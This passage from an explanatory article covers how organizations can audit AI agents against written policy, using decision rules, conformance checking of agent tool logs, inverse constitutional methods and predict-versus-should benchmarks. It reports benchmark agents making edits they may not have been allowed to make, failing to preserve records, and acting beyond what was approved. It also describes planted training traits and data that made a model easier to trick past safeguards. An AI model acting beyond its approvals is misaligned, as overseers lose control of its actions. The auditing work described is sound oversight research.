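P(pay) = a + b × (over $50) + c × (over $75) + d × (senior claimant),

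where each bracket equals 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A model that follows the rule would have a = 1, b = −1 and c = 0. One that applies the $75 tolerance would have a = 1, b = 0 and c = −1. In both cases d should be 0. If seniority matters only between $50 and $75, the equation needs another term for that combination.

This is easier with a model than with people's past decisions, where seniority and amount may be correlated. The organization can give the model invented claims that pair every amount with every level of seniority.

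An equation or rule can fit the data perfectly and still be wrong. *BPI Challenge 2020* (2020) is a public log of two years of travel-expense claims at a university. *Comparing decision mining approaches with regard to the meaningfulness of their results* (2021) used it to test software that infers decision rules from records. One method produced the rule that a claim is overspent if it exceeds the budget by more than 10.11. That rule was 100% accurate on the data, but any spending above the budget is overspending, so the threshold should have been zero. Presumably, no claim in the data went over budget by a smaller amount. Testing the rule on an invented claim that was 5 over budget would have exposed the error.

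### Comparing an agent's steps with the prescribed process

An agent can reach the right decision without following the required procedure. *Bank-World* (2026), a benchmark of banking tasks, found problems with the agent's conduct in 58 of 574 runs where its main decision was acceptable. The problems included edits that the agent might not have had permission to make and failures to preserve records, so not all were harmful. A single task accounted for 21 of the 58. In a separate set of longer tasks, the agent carried out an action that needed prior approval in 255 runs, and in 41 of those the action did not match the approval.

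Conformance checking can find such departures. It is part of process mining, the analysis of event logs from business software. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), every version of the technique needs a log of what happened and a model of the intended process. The log must identify at least the case, the activity and the time. Software can replay each case against the process model and note where it departs, or look for the permitted sequence closest to the recorded one. The result is a list of deviations and a "fitness" score for how well the case conforms.

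*Utilizing process mining in quality management* (Bakhtiari, 2025) applied process mining, including conformance checking, to 538 cases in radiation oncology. In the log, 530 cases began with the import of a CT scan. Two began with the therapist's chart check, which was the last step in 465 cases. The log alone doesn't show whether staff worked in that order or the software missed the earlier steps.

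The sequence of steps can reveal practices that the final records don't show. In a procurement audit described in Fluxicon's *Case Study* (2023), about 7% of cases began with an invoice and the purchase order came later, which indicated that some employees had bought things without authorization. Jans, Alles and Vasarhelyi, in *Internal Auditing and Process Mining*, give the example of an invoice for $100. Twenty minutes after one employee enters it, another changes the amount to $120, then signs it a minute later. The finished invoice shows only the new amount and the signature.

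Elkoussy and Perez (2026), in *AgentLTL*, adapted conformance checking to AI agents, whose logs list the software tools they call. Each rule has a weight, and the agent's compliance score is

1 − (total weight of broken rules) / (total weight of all rules).

Suppose an expense agent must open the receipt before approving a claim (weight 2), approve the claim before paying it (weight 2) and enter a cost code (weight 1). An agent that fails only to open the receipt scores 1 − 2/5, or 0.6. The score depends on how the organization chooses the weights, so the list of broken rules is more informative.

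Elkoussy and Perez tested seven models on invented procedures that required between 2 and 50 tool calls. Of the six kinds of rule they checked, every model did worst on the overall order of the steps. Blocking a wrong step and warning the agent improved compliance for five of the seven.

A company would compare the agent's log with both the prescribed process and the sequence its employees usually follow, which process-mining software can reconstruct from the employees' own logs. For example, an agent that always opens the claimant's history before paying a small claim would match the approvers' habit but not the manual. *As Transparent as Possible, System Implementation Governance Using Process Mining* (2024) notes that some of the deviations it found may reflect strategic decisions made higher up, so employees' departures from the manual aren't necessarily mistakes.

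### Turning preferences into written principles

When a company trains a model on employees' choices between answers, the data may contain no explicit rule to compare with the policy. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to extract one. Constitutional AI trains a model using a written list of principles, called a constitution. The inverse method starts with people's choices and looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce as many of those choices as possible.

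A language model first reads each pair of answers and proposes principles that could explain the choice between them, such as "select the more polite output". Software groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to all the pairs. The method discards principles that rarely apply or don't help, and ranks the rest by the number of choices they get right minus the number they get wrong.

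Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices in a public dataset to test whether the method could find preferences that a model doesn't already share. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed choices when it had no constitution, and with 66% when it had one extracted from 65 other reversed choices.

If approvers' choices produced the principle "select the decision that pays small claims without a receipt", a compliance officer could compare it with the receipt rule. But Findeis and colleagues warn that a principle can match people's choices without being the reason for them, and that several lists of principles may fit the choices equally well. Hoffman's equations for human judges had the same limitation.

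Findeis also co-wrote a June 2026 critique of the method, *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) argue there that a list of principles is not yet a decision rule, because it doesn't specify what to do when principles conflict. For instance, a list might favor both following the written policy and sparing employees paperwork, but these principles conflict on a $60 claim without a receipt.

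Clifford and colleagues applied the same principles in two ways. In one, a language model read the whole list and chose an answer. In the other, each principle counted as one vote and the majority won. The two methods agreed 73% of the time, compared with 50% for random guesses. Different models also interpreted the same principle differently. When two models both judged that a principle applied, they agreed on which answer it favored about 73% of the time, compared with 81% when the same model repeated the task.

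Filtering out weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised the agreement between the two methods to 78%, but barely improved agreement between models. Even with the improved list, the language model reproduced only about 66% of people's original choices. A company that finds a principle resembling its official policy therefore can't assume that a model trained on the same choices will follow that policy. It still has to test the model on disagreement cases.

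Another method can reveal unwanted lessons in preference data before training. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) use a sparse autoencoder, as Movva and colleagues did, to break answers down into features. They then use statistical tests to identify which features distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones. This way, they found that training on Dolci, a widely used public dataset, made a model easier to trick into ignoring its safeguards.

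They also planted traits such as overconfidence in 5% of the training prompts, to check whether they could stop a model from learning them. Most of their methods greatly reduced the planted traits. A company could similarly test its own audit by adding an invented habit to a copy of its feedback data and seeing whether the audit finds it.

### Asking what is usual and what is right

A model may have learned both policy and practice. If asked about a $60 claim without a receipt, it can correctly answer that approvers would probably pay it but shouldn't under the policy. These answers are consistent because the first is a prediction and the second is a judgment.

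*Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, November 2026) is a benchmark that tests whether models make this distinction. Each of its 697 scenarios describes two people with identical qualifications who differ in characteristics such as race, gender or social class. The scenarios cover hiring, housing, education, criminal justice, customer service and content moderation. For one prompt, the model predicts what is likely to happen, and for the other, it says what should happen. In one hiring scenario, Claude Opus 4.6 cited documented discrimination in predicting that the employer would pick the White candidate, but recommended the other candidate.

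The main score is the share of scenarios in which a model treats the two people equally when it decides, minus the share in which it does so when it predicts. For hiring, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.15 − 0.03, or 0.12. Averaged over all six areas, the six models' scores ranged from −0.14 for GPT-5.5 to 0.55 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. A high score means the model distinguishes deciding from predicting, not that its predictions are accurate.

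The scores depend heavily on wording. In a simplified prompt, removing a single word such as "should" or "likely" changed a model's average score by as much as 0.46. All six models also tended to favor whichever candidate came first when the prompt required them to pick one of two equally qualified people. A company that runs a similar test should try several wordings and swap the order of the options.

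The benchmark concerns discrimination, and nobody seems to have run an equivalent test on a company's policies and habits. A company could ask its model what approvers usually do with a claim, ask what the policy requires, and then give it the claim to process in a separate session. How the model processes the claim matters most, because it can answer both questions correctly and still pay a claim the policy forbids. Models in Camassa and Shiller's experiments were poor at predicting whether they would follow an instruction, so asking the model which standard it uses can't replace observing what it does.

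### Cases nobody thought to include

For all these tests, someone has to choose which cases or facts to examine. Ten yes-or-no facts about a claim allow 1,024 combinations, and 20 allow more than a million, so no test set can cover them all. A model might have learned to be lenient towards one office, for example, but the company would have no reason to test for that unless somebody suspected it.

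The company also doesn't fully know its own practice. Jans and colleagues point out that process mining can't detect fraud that leaves no electronic trace, and the same applies to an arrangement that approvers make by phone. The company can't build disagreement cases around a practice it doesn't know exists.

Reviewing a random sample of the model's real decisions can uncover some of these surprises, but it is likely to miss rare ones. If a habit affects one claim in 1,000, a sample of 100 claims will miss it about 90% of the time. The results also apply only to the system the company tested. A new prompt, a different set of retrieved documents or an updated model could change the decisions, so the company would have to run the tests again.
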